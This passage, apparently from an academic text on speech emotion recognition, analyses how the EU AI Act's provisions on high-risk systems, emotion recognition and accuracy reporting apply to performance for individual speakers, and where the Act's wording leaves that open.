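The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mentions performance for individual people in two places, both of which apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to give organisations that use the system instructions that include, "when appropriate, its performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons". Annex IV requires the technical documentation that the provider keeps for the authorities to include "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" and the expected overall accuracy.

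These duties don't apply yet. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as toys.

The Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use and defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes voice data but not the words of a written message. Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre therefore can't use such a system to monitor its employees' moods. Sorting calls by how angry the customers sound falls outside the ban, but it is a high-risk use, and the company has to tell callers about it.

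The Act doesn't define "specific persons", which could mean each user or kinds of people, such as those with a speech impairment. The first reading would be hard to apply literally because a provider can't test every future customer before selling a system, but the provider could report how scores varied among the people in its test set. The Act also doesn't specify which metric to use, how many examples each person must supply or when reporting is "appropriate".

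It also does not set a maximum gap or a minimum score for each person. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and makes providers declare their metrics. Article 9 requires them to test against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. A provider could choose a minimum for every test speaker, which would put the sufficientarian standard into practice. It could also report one pooled UAR with separate figures for men and women, which the wording does not clearly rule out.
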